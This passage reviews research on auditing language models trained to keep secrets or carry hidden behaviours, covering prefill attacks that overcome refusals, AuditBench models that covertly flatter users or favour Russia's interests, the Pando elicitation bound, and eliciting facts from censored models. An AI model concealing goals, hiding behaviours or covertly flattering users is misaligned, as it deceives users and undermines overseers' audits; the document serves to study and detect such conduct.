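Without hints, the auditor almost never guessed the word and was right about the gender half the time. Neither the questions nor the refusals revealed the gender, but an auditor that also saw a prefilled reply was right more than 95% of the time. This is the study's strongest evidence of elicited stored knowledge. The original model would average 50% on the same prefills, because it would give the same answers whichever gender counted as correct.

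The encoded-instruction model did just as well with prefills, but the instruction was in its prompt. The result therefore shows only how easily the researchers overcame its refusal to decode, not what it had stored.

The secret-word model almost never produced its word in this test, although the earlier task had shown that it had learned the word. After a prefill, it often output a wrong word, such as "secret". When the researchers also asked for the word in another language, the success rate rose sharply. They suspect that training had suppressed the English word. Without the earlier task, an experimenter might have taken the low score as evidence that the model had not learned a secret word.

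### How training can make a secret too easy to read

For an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word and gender models without mixing in ordinary conversations. This biased the models' activations towards their secrets, and the researchers report that it made the activation methods unrealistically effective on the secret-word model. For the final version, they added ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-related material.

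Testing the readouts on the original model can't detect this problem. That model never had the biased training, so the readouts would still fail on it, and the method would appear to pass the test. This control shows that the information came from the secret-keeping training, but not that secrets acquired in other ways would be as easy to read.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much the training method matters. They trained 61 models of about a billion parameters, each with one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. An investigator that didn't know the quirks read samples of the models' ordinary output.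 It could partly identify the submarine quirk in models trained on one type of document, so the researchers left that group out of the main results.

Even with these controls, the success of activation methods varied widely with the training method, the quirk and the model. Quirks were often harder to read when the researchers blended them into one of the model's original training stages instead of adding them afterwards, and generally much harder to read when the model had learned them by imitating another model's answers. A success rate on one set of secret-keeping models is therefore a poor predictor of the rate on others.

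### The auditor knows what to look for

Cywiński and colleagues told the auditor what kind of secret each model had. For the gender model, the auditor only had to choose between "male" and "female", and when the activation methods produced long lists of descriptions, a first step removed those unrelated to gender. This doesn't favour any method over the transcript-only baseline, because the auditor had the same information in every condition. But an auditor that didn't know the secret concerned gender might overlook the same descriptions.

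The researchers also used their knowledge of the secrets to tune the methods. For the gender model, they tried ten prefills on a separate set of prompts and kept the best. Success rates ranged from 45% to 88%. An auditor that didn't know the secret couldn't choose this way, because it would have no right answers to score the prefills against.

Later tests on the same models have kept this advantage. Karvonen and colleagues asked their activation oracles "What is the secret word in this text?", which reveals that there is a secret word. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) used 20 secret words, so always giving the same word would succeed only 5% of the time, but its question about gender offered the oracle a choice between male and female.

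The auditor was also weak. A more capable one might guess "gold" from a single hint nearly every time, and Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a person or a capable model could uncover the secrets through a longer conversation. Auditors might then have less use for activation methods, but that wouldn't change the evidence that these methods had read stored information.

### Auditors that don't know the secret's type

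In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave the auditor less help. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They told the auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, only that the model had a hidden behaviour. The auditor could question the model over many turns before making ten predictions, and it succeeded if any of them matched the behaviour.

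With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. This is a more demanding baseline than a single transcript, because the auditor could follow up on anything suspicious. The best additional tool raised the rate to 58.0% by generating many varied prompts for the model to continue as plain text. Tools that used the model's activations improved results for models trained with some methods and worsened them for others.

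Ten predictions are more likely than one to include a lucky match with the planted behaviour. If each had an independent 3% chance of matching (an invented figure), at least one would match in 26% of runs. Sheshadri and colleagues note that they didn't remove the original model's existing quirks, so an auditor may find a real problem that isn't the planted one. Researchers could estimate the rate of lucky matches by scoring each set of predictions against the 13 behaviours that the model wasn't trained to have.

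All 56 models showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did, but a small difference may not be enough for a fair test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) set a stricter standard for 13 AuditBench models based on the smaller Qwen3 14B. A model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and the 95% confidence interval for its increase over the original Qwen's rate had to lie entirely above 20 percentage points. Only seven passed. An auditor who finds nothing in one of the other six may have had little hidden behaviour to find.

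### Does a tool add anything to the transcript?

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) focuses on cases where an auditor could have found the secret just by questioning the model. In these cases, a tool that reads activations may get credit for information that questioning would have revealed. *Pando* calls this problem the elicitation confounder.

The researchers trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, such as whether to buy a car with certain features. The auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. The researchers put the rules in the weights because a tool could have read a rule directly from the prompt, as with the encoded instructions. They trained some models to explain their rule truthfully and others to give a false explanation, and gave the rest no training in explaining themselves.

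Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a tool can help. Let $A_0$ be the best accuracy that any auditor could reach from the ten decisions and the model's explanation, and $A_1$ the best accuracy with the tool's output as well. Then

$$A_1 - A_0 \le \sqrt{I/2},$$

where $I$ is the information that the tool's output gives about the model's next decision beyond what the auditor could already work out. If $I$ is zero, the tool can't help a perfect auditor. But it may still help a weak one, for example by restating a hint more plainly. A gain over the transcript-only baseline is therefore better evidence of new information when the auditor is strong. *Pando* used GPT-5.1 to work out the rules.

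When models explained their rules truthfully, asking for an explanation worked at least as well as any tool. When they gave no explanation or a false one, tools that trace which parts of the input influenced a decision raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Two kinds of readout had helped Cywiński and colleagues' auditor find the secret word, but they gave no reliable benefit here. These readouts produce lists of words, which may be better suited to revealing a secret word than to revealing a rule with several conditions.

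### Secrets that nobody planted

All these experiments use secrets that researchers added on purpose. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether tools that succeed on such secrets will also work on behaviours that arise naturally. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) instead studies Qwen and other Chinese models that censor political topics but sometimes answer questions about them correctly.

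The researchers couldn't look up what the censored models had stored, so they built a reference list of more than 1,500 facts from the answers of GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model of similar ability. GPT-4.1 mini's score on the 90 test questions served as an upper bound. This bound is looser than the one obtained by telling a model the secret, because a censored model may never have learned some of the facts in GPT-4.1 mini's answers.

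Casademunt and colleagues trained the censored models to be honest about unrelated subjects. Over ten responses per question, the share of reference facts that Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking gave correctly rose from 26% to 73%. The training data contained nothing about the censored topics, so it couldn't have supplied the facts. Some of the data came from Western models and could in principle have transferred those models' views, but data generated by the censored models themselves generally worked better. They conclude that the facts must have come from the models' internal knowledge.

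That is probably true of many of the facts, especially specific ones such as the use of the "Tank Man" image to commemorate the Tiananmen Square protests. But these controls don't measure guessing. One test question asks how policies in Xinjiang have reportedly affected Uyghur cultural traditions. A model that had stopped defending the government could guess that the policies restricted language and religion. One of the prompting methods makes that guess easier, because it describes the usual answer as government-approved and asks for an unbiased one.

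An experimenter could ask the same models about policies in an invented region. If they reported restrictions on language and religion there too, some of their correct answers about Xinjiang might be guesses from the wording of the question.
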